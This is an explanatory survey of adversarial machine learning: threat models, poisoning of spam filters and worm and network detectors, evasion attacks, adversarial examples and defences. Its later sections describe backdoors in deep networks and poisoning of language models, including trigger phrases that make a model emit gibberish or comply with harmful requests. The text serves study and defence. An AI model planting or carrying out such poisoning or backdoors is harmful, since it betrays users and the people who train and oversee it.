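- His capability covers whether he can change training or test data, how many examples he controls, and which features he can alter and by how much.

If the attacker is rational, these determine what he will do. Biggio and Roli write his decision as an optimisation problem. He starts with a set of samples D and can turn it into any set D′ in a collection Φ(D), which represents his capability. His knowledge is θ, and 𝒜 measures how well the result serves his goal. He then chooses the D′ that solves

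maximise 𝒜(D′, θ), subject to D′ ∈ Φ(D)

For the spammer whose message contains "free" and "pills", adding a word costs 1 and disguising one costs 2. Let 𝒜 be the filter's score with its sign reversed, and let Φ contain every version of the message that costs at most 4. His best choice is to disguise "free" and add both "meeting" and "attached", which lowers the score from 3.6 to −1.3. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model would leave out "attached" and stop at −0.2, because he wants the lowest-cost message that gets past the filter.

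The extra word is useful if the attacker's knowledge is imperfect. Suppose he has used his own filter to estimate the weights, and he puts "meeting" at −1.2 when its true weight is −0.9. The message without the extra word then scores +0.1 and the filter blocks it, while the message with the extra word scores −1.0 and still passes.

The same formula covers poisoning. D′ is then the set of messages the attacker inserts into the training data, and 𝒜 measures how badly the filter performs after training on them.

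Biggio and Roli also divide attacks by **error specificity**. If a classifier has more than two classes, an attacker may want one particular wrong answer (a stop sign read as a speed limit sign) or accept any wrong answer. Some deep-learning researchers call these "targeted" and "indiscriminate" attacks. In the Berkeley scheme, "targeted" refers to which input the classifier gets wrong, not to which wrong answer it gives, so the word can mean different things in papers from the two strands.

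### Reactive and proactive security

Biggio and colleagues call an arms race **reactive** if defenders respond only after a new attack has appeared, as happened with image spam. They recommend a **proactive** one, in which the designer simulates likely attacks before releasing the system, measures the damage and adds defences where necessary.

Testing on held-out data doesn't show how a system will perform against new attacks, because the data contain only attacks that someone has already tried. Biggio and colleagues propose a "what-if" analysis, in which the designer specifies an attacker, works out the attacker's best strategy and changes the test data (or the training data, for poisoning) accordingly.

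Repeating this for increasingly strong attackers gives a **security evaluation curve**, which plots performance against attack strength. Biggio and Roli illustrate it with two hypothetical classifiers. The one that is more accurate without an attack loses accuracy faster under attack.

The two five-word filters behave the same way. One gives "free" and "pills" weights of 2.6 and 1.0, and the other gives them 1.8 each. Suppose a designer tests both filters on 50 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages. Four of the legitimate messages contain "pills" and "meeting", and the other 46 contain only good words. All 50 spam messages contain "free" and "pills", and 20 of them also contain "meeting". The spammer knows the weights and has a fixed budget for each message.

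| Budget per message | Accuracy, uneven weights | Accuracy, even weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96% |
| 1 | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% |
| 3 | 50% | 76% |
| 4 | 50% | 46% |

Without an attack, the uneven filter is better, because the even one blocks the four legitimate messages that mention pills. With a budget of 2, the spammer can disguise "free" in the 20 messages that already contain "meeting", which gets them past the uneven filter but not the even one. With a budget of 4, he gets everything past both, and the uneven filter is better again because it delivers all the legitimate mail. A designer who tested only one attack strength could conclude that either filter is better, depending on the strength chosen.

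Biggio and colleagues argue that proactive design slows the arms race, because attackers need more time and skill to find a weakness. This is plausible, but designers can simulate only the attacks they have thought of. Barreno and colleagues had already warned in 2006 that testing algorithms against particular attacks would itself lead to an arms race, as adversaries found attacks that the tests represented poorly.

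### Backdoors and stolen models

Some attacks, such as backdoors, do not fit the Berkeley scheme easily. A backdoor makes a model err only on inputs that contain a chosen trigger. The attacker needs access during training to plant it, and again later to present the trigger. The scheme allows for this, since a causative attacker may also manipulate test data, but the label "causative" does not show whether the attack requires it. Someone who trains a filter to block normal mail need do nothing more, whereas a backdoor has no effect until an input with the trigger reaches the model, which gives the defender a second chance to stop the attack.

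Some backdoor attackers tamper with a trained network and publish it for other people to build on, without ever touching the victim's training data. The Berkeley definition of a causative attack mentions only control over training data. Biggio and Roli extend the category to cover manipulation of the trained model, and classify backdoors as poisoning attacks on integrity because the system works normally on inputs without the attacker's trigger. Specificity is harder to assign. A backdoor is narrow in that it affects only inputs with the trigger, but the attacker may be able to add it to almost any input.

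Model stealing raises a problem for a different axis, the type of security violation. Someone who queries a model until he can build a working copy has caused no errors, so he has violated neither integrity nor availability. Barreno and colleagues remarked in 2006 that a classifier's decision boundary may contain confidential information, but their scheme had no category for stealing it. The privacy category of Huang and colleagues is closer, but they were mainly concerned with the system's users and training data, while model stealing harms the model's owner. Biggio and Roli define privacy violations more broadly, to include obtaining information about the system itself, and they classify model stealing as one.

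Stealing a model can also be preparation for another attack. A spammer who has copied a filter can use the copy's weights to choose his words. A thief who wants to sell the copy would send the same queries, so only the attacker's goal separates the two cases. This is a good reason to classify attacks by goal first, as the Cagliari group did, but a defender who sees the queries may have no way of knowing the goal.

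### Workshops and open questions

Chan and Lippmann (2006) counted two edited books and two workshops on machine learning for computer security when they introduced a special topic on the subject in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Most of this work used learning to detect attacks, whereas the 2007 NIPS workshop focused on attacks against the learning systems themselves. Its organisers wanted to find out whether different security applications shared problems and solutions, and whether machine learning could work well against adversaries. They also hoped to get security and machine learning researchers talking to each other.

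Pavel Laskov (Fraunhofer FIRST and the University of Tübingen) and Richard Lippmann (MIT Lincoln Laboratory) followed this with a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. In the call for papers, Laskov (2008) wrote that the behaviour of learning systems in adversarial environments was "not well understood". He asked how much effort an attacker needs to reach a given goal, and how accuracy might trade off against robustness. The issue came out in 2010 with four papers. One was the Berkeley taxonomy, and the others dealt with missing and corrupted features, malicious code that rewrites itself, and web pages built to manipulate search engines.

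The community also met regularly at the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec). Tygar gave his talk there in 2010, Huang and colleagues presented their paper there in 2011, and the workshop had reached its tenth edition by 2017.

In September 2012, Laskov, Roli, Tygar and Anthony Joseph of Berkeley organised a week-long workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Blaine Nelson, who had moved from Berkeley to Tübingen, coordinated it. *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, by Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, reports 22 invited talks on subjects including game theory, privacy, measures of security and the detection of malicious advertisements.

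The organisers published a manifesto under the same title in 2013, in which Joseph and colleagues called for formal methods with provable security guarantees. Barreno and colleagues had already listed security proofs as an open problem in 2006, along with how to measure the effects of attacks, how to detect an adversary from the side effects of their actions, whether retraining can avoid an arms race, and how much depends on keeping information secret. The Cagliari group's curves were one answer to the measurement question, but they show only how a classifier performs against the simulated attacks, while a proof would have to cover every attack of a given strength.

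The manifesto also named areas outside traditional computer security where similar problems might arise, such as plagiarism detection, sentiment analysis and computer vision. It mentioned vision mainly because of biometrics, where impostors were an obvious threat. In July 2022 Laskov again helped organise a Dagstuhl seminar on the security of machine learning, along with Biggio, Carlini and others. They aimed to identify research that could lead to a scientific foundation for the subject.

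## Poisoning: attacks on the training data

Spam filters and intrusion detectors have to keep learning because spam and attacks change, and some of their training data comes from attackers. An attacker usually cannot edit the stored data but can add to it by sending more messages or traffic. Security researchers therefore began studying poisoning several years before deep networks became the usual target.

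### Misleading a worm detector

A worm is a program that spreads by breaking into one computer after another over a network. In the mid-2000s, researchers were building systems to collect samples of a new worm's traffic and derive a "signature", a pattern for recognising and blocking it. One of these systems, Polygraph, targeted worms that scramble most of their code in every copy. Each copy must still contain certain strings of bytes to exploit the flaw in the victim's software. One version of Polygraph found every string that all the samples shared, and blocked any traffic that contained all of them.

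Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, showed that a worm's author could defeat this version by adding useless strings to the worm. Polygraph cannot distinguish these from the necessary strings, so it includes them in the signature. The author then leaves one out, and the signature no longer matches the worm. Each time Polygraph catches a new sample and corrects the signature, the author leaves out another. If the author adds 400 useless strings, the signature blocks nothing until Polygraph has collected 400 samples.

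In a variant of the attack, each copy of the worm contains each useless string with probability p, so the author does not have to keep track of the signature. After s samples, about 400pˢ of the useless strings have turned up in every sample by chance, and the signature misses a share of new copies equal to

1 − p^(400pˢ)

With p = 0.995, the signature still contains about 147 useless strings after 200 samples, and it misses 52 percent of new copies.

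Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers, with a defender who monitors 1,000 addresses and distributes each new signature instantly. Without useless strings, the worm infected 4,990 computers before the defender had a correct signature. With them, it infected 330,000 when its author dropped the strings one at a time, and 305,000 with the random method.

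All the samples in these attacks are correctly labeled, because they are copies of the worm. A more reliable check on the samples would therefore not stop the useless strings, though it would stop an earlier attack on Polygraph by Perdisci and colleagues, which relied on getting the system to mistake harmless traffic for worm samples.

Another version of Polygraph gave each string a weight, like a naive Bayes spam filter, and used harmless traffic to set its threshold. Strings that never occur in harmless traffic do not affect this threshold, so the attacks above fail. But the attacker can borrow strings from an uncommon kind of legitimate request and put only some of them in each copy of the worm. The legitimate requests contain all of these strings, so they match the signature more strongly than the worm does. The defender then has to block those requests or let every copy of the worm through.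 *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, a conference talk, announced lower bounds on how quickly any algorithm that extracts such patterns, including Polygraph, can find the right signature when an adversary interferes.

### Making a spam filter block real mail

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that the attacker can write the body of his messages but not the headers, and that the filter always trains on these messages labeled as spam. The attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that the user turns it off.

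In their "dictionary attack", each message contains a huge list of ordinary words. SpamBayes gives a word a score between 0 and 1, which (before some smoothing) is

(share of spam containing it) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose the filter trains on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. A colleague's surname occurs in 20 of the legitimate messages and no spam, so its spam score is 0. After 100 attack messages containing the name are added, it occurs in 100 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. If the attack messages also contain a common word such as "meeting", which was already in 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages, that word's score rises only from 0.09 to 0.16. The attack mainly affects rarer words, which are often the ones that mark a message as genuine.

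Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack messages to a spam filter's training set of 10,000 messages. When the attack messages contained a list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure". An English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. The attacker's share of about 1 percent of the messages is a little misleading because the attack messages are so long. When they made up 2 percent of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail.

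An attacker who wants to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, can use far fewer words. He sends spam containing the words he expects in the bid. In tests on 20 target messages with 300 attack messages each, guessing 30 percent of a target's words changed the filter's classification of 60 percent of the targets.

### Changing what counts as normal

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, poisoned a detector that uses no labels. The detector monitors the links of a large network with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions account for most of the normal variation. The detector raises an alarm when a new measurement lies too far from these directions.

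Suppose the traffic on each of two links, A and B, has a variance of 5, and their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is 4. The main direction is then (1, 1), an equal change on both links. A flood of 10 extra units on link A alone lies 10/√2 ≈ 7.1 units from this direction, so an alarm level of 6 catches it. If the attacker first adds random amounts of traffic to link A, raising its variance to 11, the main direction becomes (2, 1), because link A now often varies by itself. The same flood is then only 10/√5 ≈ 4.5 units away and doesn't trigger the alarm.

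The group tested this kind of attack on traffic from Abilene, a network with 12 main nodes. The detector missed 4 percent of attacks when its training data was clean and 24 percent when the attacker had increased traffic on the relevant links by an average of 10 percent during training. The attacker needed much less extra traffic if he increased it gradually over several rounds of retraining, which the group called a "Boiling Frog" attack.

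### How much data the attacker needs

The spherical detector of Barreno and colleagues accepts events within a distance R of the mean of its training data. If it starts with n events, the attacker's first event can move the mean by at most R/(n + 1), his second by at most R/(n + 2), and so on, so the number of events he needs can grow exponentially with the distance he wants to move it.

After m such events, the mean has moved by R(1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(n + m)), which is slightly less than R ln((n + m)/n). To move it by a distance D, the attacker therefore needs at least

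m = n(e^(D/R) − 1)

events, and for realistic values of n this is very close to the true number. The exponential makes the detector look quite safe, but it depends on the detector never forgetting anything. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, pointed out that such a detector also adapts poorly to honest changes in traffic. They studied detectors with a fixed memory of n events, where each new event replaces an old one.

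In the simplest case, the detector stores only the mean and gives each new event a weight of 1/n. Every attack event then moves the mean by R/n, however many came before it, so the attacker needs only nD/R events. With n = 100 and R = 1:

| Distance moved | Detector keeps all data | Detector forgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
| 2 | 639 | 200 |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 1,000 |

These figures assume that all new traffic comes from the attacker. If he supplies only a fraction ν of it, honest events pull the mean back. Once the mean has moved by d, an average honest event pulls it back by d/n, while each attack event still pushes it forward by R/n. The two balance when νR = (1 − ν)d, so the mean settles at

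d = νR/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 10 percent of the traffic can move the mean by at most a ninth of the radius, no matter how long the attack lasts. To move it by a full radius, the attacker needs to control half the traffic.

This limit assumes that the detector accepts all honest events. As the sphere moves, it starts to reject some of them, and the rejected events no longer pull it back. But each of these rejections is a false alarm, which the operator may notice. Kloft and Laskov therefore derived a second limit on the attacker's progress, for when the false alarm rate has to stay below a fixed level. Their experiments with real web traffic and exploits agreed closely with the theory.

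### Computing the most harmful example

The best position for an attack event is obvious for a sphere but not for most classifiers, because changing one training example changes the trained model in a complicated way. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gave a method for computing a good position.

The attacker chooses a label y_c for his example and looks for the features x_c that do the most damage. He measures damage on a separate set of examples (x_k, y_k), using the usual penalty for a support vector machine:

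maximise over x_c: Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k)), where f is the classifier trained on the original data plus (x_c, y_c)

This is a two-level optimisation problem. The inner level is ordinary training, a search for the classifier with the lowest penalty on the training data. The outer level is a search for the attack example that makes the trained classifier as bad as possible.

A simpler classifier shows how the levels interact. Suppose class A has training examples at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and class B at 7, 8 and 9. The classifier puts its threshold halfway between the two class averages, at 5. If the attacker adds an example at x and labels it A, the threshold becomes

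½((6 + x)/4 + 8) = 4.75 + x/8

so each unit he adds to x moves the threshold by an eighth of a unit. With x = 20 the threshold is 7.25, and the classifier gets the B example at 7 wrong.

A support vector machine has no such formula for its boundary, but its solution must satisfy certain equations. When the attack example x_c moves slightly, the solution must change so that these equations still hold. Biggio and colleagues used this to calculate how the boundary responds, and from that the gradient of the damage. The attacker takes a small step along the gradient, updates the classifier and repeats. This finds a good local maximum, though not necessarily the best possible example.

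They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with classifiers that distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each attack started from an image with the wrong label, for example a 7 labelled as a 1. In the runs they show, adding a single optimised image to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The wrong label accounts for only part of this increase, because the optimised images raised the error rate significantly more than the images they started from. The optimisation also changed the images visibly, straightening the lower part of the 7 so that it looked more like a 1.

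One image in 101 is just under 1 percent of the data. At that level, Kearns and Li's theorem rules out only a guarantee of an error rate below 1 percent, so it does not explain most of the damage. That damage probably occurs because this method is so sensitive when it has only 100 examples.

The attacker in these experiments has advantages that a real one might lack. He knows the training data, although Biggio and colleagues suggest that he could use similar data instead. He also chooses the label, whereas a spammer has to rely on the user to label his messages. And he can use whatever pixel values he computes, because any set of them is an image, but a spammer who has computed the ideal features still has to write a message that has them.

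### Removing bad data and resisting it

One way to defend against poisoning is to remove harmful examples before training. Nelson and colleagues proposed a method for this, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). To check a message, they trained a filter on 20 other messages, with and without the suspect one, and compared its accuracy on 50 more. They repeated this five times with different samples. Every type of dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the attack messages without rejecting any ordinary spam.

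RONI failed against attacks that targeted one particular message. Training on spam that contains a competitor's name has little effect on how the filter classifies the mail the user already has, so the test misses it. RONI might also miss a gradual attack, in which no single example has much effect.

Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds after each round of training, since the dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. This stopped the filter from marking legitimate messages as spam, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1 percent of the training messages.

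The alternative is to keep the bad data but use **robust statistics**, which a few extreme values cannot change much. If nine measurements between 9 and 11 have a mean of 10, adding one of 110 raises the mean to 20, while the median stays between 9 and 11. PCA is as vulnerable as the mean because it relies on variance, which depends on squared distances. Rubinstein's group replaced it with a more robust way of finding the main directions in the data, and the new detector withstood their poisoning with far fewer false alarms than PCA.

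Robust statistics cannot help once the attacker controls most of the data, and even an attacker who controls less can shift a median slightly with values that look normal. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues described a more general trade-off, in which a learner that relies more on prior assumptions is harder to mislead but slower to learn from honest data. They also suggested testing each newly trained detector on a set of known intrusions. This would reveal an attack that made the detector worse overall, but perhaps not one that made it accept a single new exploit.

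### Backdoors in deep networks

Early work on attacks against deep networks mostly concerned changes to inputs at test time. The two-level method was hard to apply to these networks, partly because each step requires retraining, which is slow for a large network. Many researchers also used standard image collections that nobody had any reason to poison.

Poisoning returned to prominence with backdoors. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a network that recognised American street signs correctly but identified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. They were concerned about people who pay someone else to train a network or who download an already trained one. The backdoor could still do damage after the victim had retrained the network for a different task.

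A backdoor evades RONI and most ordinary testing, because the user would have to guess the trigger to see anything wrong. Researchers therefore developed new defences, which *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups by when they are applied. Before training, the defender can look for suspicious examples and remove them. During training, the defender can favour examples that seem reliable. After training, the defender can use a small set of clean data to check the model for signs of a backdoor, identify inputs that contain a trigger, or train the bad behaviour out of the model.

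### Poisoning language models

Large language models first learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

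Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models, covering all four sizes, trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered among the clean ones, that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

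They measured success by the rise in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would have to choose between at each step. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 for every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

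Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern for other backdoors. They continued training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. When they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent, success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

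This differs from the spherical detector, where the attacker needs twice as many events if the defender starts with twice as many. One likely reason is that every honest event helps hold the sphere's mean in place, whereas clean text hardly ever contains the trigger and so gives the model almost no evidence against the backdoor. Similarly, SpamBayes gives a word that occurs only in spam a score close to 1, however much legitimate mail the filter has been trained on. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. Clean data still has some effect, since the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

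The result does not conflict with Kearns and Li's theorem either, because the theorem limits the error rate on honest data and a backdoor barely changes that rate.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they cite conflicting evidence from earlier work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides some evidence that this training weakens poisoning. In its attack, which uses no trigger, text added to public discussions makes a model favour one of two entities, such as competing products. When 0.1 percent of the training tokens were poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 73.9 percent of the time, up from 55.3 percent. Instruction tuning removed about 60 percent of this effect in that model and more than 85 percent in models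 with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. These models are all small, and a backdoor might last longer because ordinary instruction tuning would not include the trigger.

They also tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more data. *PoisonForge* (2026) suggests that a few poisoned examples in instruction tuning can have a large effect, but that the effect depends on the behaviour. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make models insert unwanted content when they performed a particular task. When the content was a year, the examples contained only 7 different years, but the models produced 39 on average. When it was a person's name, the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen.

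For some kinds of harm, the percentage of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much poisoned text worsens a model's predictions of clean text. This damage approximately follows a power law in the percentage of poisoned data, and the relationship changes as training continues. A fixed number of poisoned documents therefore does less general damage as the training set grows, but it may still be enough to plant a backdoor.

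Getting text or images into a training set can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60. But the attacker has to settle on an attack before training, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Souly and colleagues gave this as a reason for publishing their results. Even so, 250 documents are hard to find among 260 billion tokens, and the search does not get easier as training sets grow.

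## Adversarial examples: one phenomenon found by two groups

An attacker who cannot reach the training data has to attack the finished model. Around 2010, security researchers had effective attacks on linear classifiers, such as spam filters. They could also attack "convex-inducing" classifiers, which split the inputs into two regions, at least one of them without dents or holes. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that these methods did not cover neural networks or nonlinear support vector machines. According to Biggio and Roli, the idea that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade was becoming popular.

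### A malware detector that seemed safe

*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, by Šrndić and Laskov, provided strong evidence for this idea in February 2013. A PDF file can carry code that runs when someone opens it, and attackers have many ways to hide the code. Šrndić and Laskov therefore ignored the content and used the file's structure. A PDF is roughly a tree of objects, and their detector recorded which of 6,087 paths through the tree were present. The path /OpenAction/JS, for example, suggests malware, while /Metadata suggests a harmless file, because malware authors tend to leave metadata out to keep files small. In one test the detector missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of about 90,000 harmless ones.

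The classifier was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It compares a new file x with stored training files xᵢ and computes the score

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where yᵢ is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a harmless one, ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the L2 distance, and training sets αᵢ and b. Each stored file moves the score towards its own class, by an amount that shrinks with distance. In a linear classifier, adding a path always changes the score by the same amount. Here the effect depends on everything else in the file.

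Šrndić and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the model but can only add to a malicious file, since removing parts might break the attack. They took the file that the classifier scored as most clearly harmless and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. A linear support vector machine's accuracy fell to about 50 percent. With the RBF kernel, the number of missed files rose only from 28 to 30. They reported a success rate of 0.025 percent, although two additional misses in 5,000 files is 0.04 percent.

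They said they had no rigorous explanation for this. They guessed that the features the classifier uses lie behind a complex nonlinear transformation that an attacker would find hard to invert. They also suggested that the easier a model is to interpret, the easier it is to evade. Decision trees, which classify by a series of simple tests, were the easiest.

The experiment showed only that one attack failed. The attacker used the same disguise for all 5,000 files and consulted the model only to choose it. Biggio and Roli object that such an attack suits a linear classifier, and that surviving it is little evidence of how the system would handle an attack designed for a nonlinear one. In the same year, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, reported a different technique, "reverse mimicry", which they said could easily defeat detectors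 that rely on a PDF's structure.

### Following the gradient

Biggio and Roli recall that the paper made them wonder how to find the features that matter to a nonlinear classifier. The gradient of the classifier's score identifies these features. Biggio and Roli worked out the attack with Šrndić, Laskov and others in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013.

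The attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for the x that solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the amount of change and d_max is his budget. He follows the gradient downhill in small steps until the score stops falling, and returns to the nearest permitted point whenever he exceeds the budget. For the RBF kernel, the gradient is a sum of arrows along the lines between the current sample and the stored ones, with the nearby ones counting most. He never has to invert the nonlinear transformation, because he only needs to know which way is downhill from where he stands.

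Biggio and colleagues tested this on another PDF detector, which counts about 100 keywords. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half of them for training, and set the threshold so that the detector flagged 0.5 percent of harmless files. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords and remove none. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding one keyword until it reached the maximum count, then moved on to the next. The RBF version was more secure, but the attack evaded it too. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, describes this work as the first demonstration that nonlinear malware detectors can be vulnerable at test time.

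It did not directly refute the earlier result, because the features were different. Biggio and Roli report that Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

Neural networks at first appeared much more robust than support vector machines. The networks in this experiment converted an internal score h into an output between 0 and 1 with g = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), so the output's gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where g is 0.5, but only about 0.001 for a file classified as malicious with an output of 0.999. The output is almost flat around such a file, so the attack stopped after a few steps.

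Biggio and colleagues solved this by also rewarding resemblance to harmless files:

minimise g(x) − λp(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here p(x) estimates how densely harmless files cluster around x, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The term gives the attack a direction even where g is flat, and steers it away from regions with no training data, where the classifier's score is largely arbitrary and a substitute model is unreliable. With this term, the attack evaded the neural networks as well. The term hindered the attack on the linear classifier, where the direct route was already the best.

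In the limited-knowledge version, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier, but not the training data or the learned parameters. He collects 100 files, labels them by querying the target, trains a **substitute model** on the labelled files and attacks the substitute. Without the extra term, the resulting files evaded the real detector almost as often as those from an attacker with full knowledge. But the conditions were favourable, because the attacker's files came from the same collection as the target's training data and his substitute was the same kind of classifier. An attacker who has to collect malware elsewhere might do worse.

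Biggio and colleagues also illustrated the method on images, because readers can see the attack's effects. They made a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7 by changing the image by a total of up to 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to turning about 20 of its 784 pixels from black to white. When they minimised only the score, the result barely resembled a 7, but the classifier reliably accepted it as one. With the extra term, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. They did not try to hide the changes. Biggio and Roli later described these as the first adversarial examples on digits against nonlinear algorithms, but the original paper describes the target as a linear support vector machine and reports nonlinear results only for PDF files.

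### What does a network represent?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wrote *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) to understand what deep networks learn, with no attacker in mind. Researchers often tried to interpret a single unit in a network by looking for what the images that made it respond most strongly had in common. One unit in a digit network, for instance, responded most to images with a round lower stroke. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that produced the strongest responses in random combinations of units were just as coherent, which suggests that single units have no special meaning.

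They then looked at how stable a network's answers are. Researchers generally assumed that a network which classifies an image correctly would do the same for any image extremely close to it. To test this, they looked for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The m pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the last condition keeps them in that range. Finding the exact answer is hard in general, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised

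c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network assigns the label l. Raising c puts more weight on keeping the change small and less on getting the wrong label. They searched for a value of c at which the label changed.

The changes that Szegedy and colleagues found were nearly invisible. Biggio and Roli write that the group had expected the background or the shape of the object to change. AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, labelled one altered picture after another "ostrich". Over 64 images, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065, which is less than 2 grey levels out of 255. Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied, and called the altered images "adversarial examples".

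Random changes have a much weaker effect. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, made digits almost unreadable, yet about half still got the right label. A deliberately chosen change of about 0.06 was enough to reduce accuracy to zero.

Simpler models had the same weakness. Fooling a linear digit classifier took an average distortion of 0.062, and fooling two small networks, each with two hidden layers, took 0.058 and 0.065. A heavy penalty on large weights raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14 but also raised its error rate on ordinary digits from 7.4 to 20 percent. Lowd and Meek had faced a milder version of this trade-off when they penalised the large weights of their spam filter.

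Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much a network can amplify a small change to its input. If each layer enlarges the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, the whole network enlarges it by at most the product of these factors. Their bounds for AlexNet's eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. A low product would prove that no tiny change could alter the answer, but a high one proves very little, because a real image is unlikely to produce the worst case in every layer at once.

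### Transfer between models

Adversarial examples might have exploited accidental weak spots particular to each network. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into two halves, trained networks on each half, and showed each network the examples made for a network trained on the other half. They tested both the smallest changes that fooled the network they were made for and enlarged versions of the same changes.

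| Distortion | Errors from examples made for the other network | Errors from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.06 (smallest) | 5–8% | 2–3% |
| 0.1 (enlarged) | 22–50% | about 3% |

The smallest changes hardly transferred from one network to another, compared with the error rate of about 2 percent that these networks had on unaltered digits. Larger changes transferred much better, although random noise of the same size still had almost no effect. When changes made for one network were tested on another with different layer sizes but the same training data, enlarging them raised the error rate from 6–26 percent to 96–98 percent.

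An attacker with a substitute model relies on this effect. The smallest change puts an image only just past the first network's boundary, so it may not cross the second network's boundary, which is in a slightly different place. Biggio and colleagues' attacker had more success with a substitute. One likely reason is that the attacker kept lowering the score after crossing the boundary, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

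### The smallest change or the worst mistake

The two groups had therefore defined different problems. Let s_k be the classifier's score for the correct class k and let s_l be the highest score for any other class. In a common notation, Szegedy and colleagues' problem (for any wrong label) is

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

and that of Biggio and colleagues, extended to several classes, is

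maximise s_l(x′) − s_k(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

The first approach finds the smallest change that causes a mistake, which measures how sensitive a classifier is. The second finds how far wrong the classifier can go when the amount of change is limited, which measures how badly it can fail against an attacker of a given strength. A spammer taking the first approach would change a message just enough to get past the filter, while one taking the second would use all the changes available to him to get past it by as wide a margin as possible.

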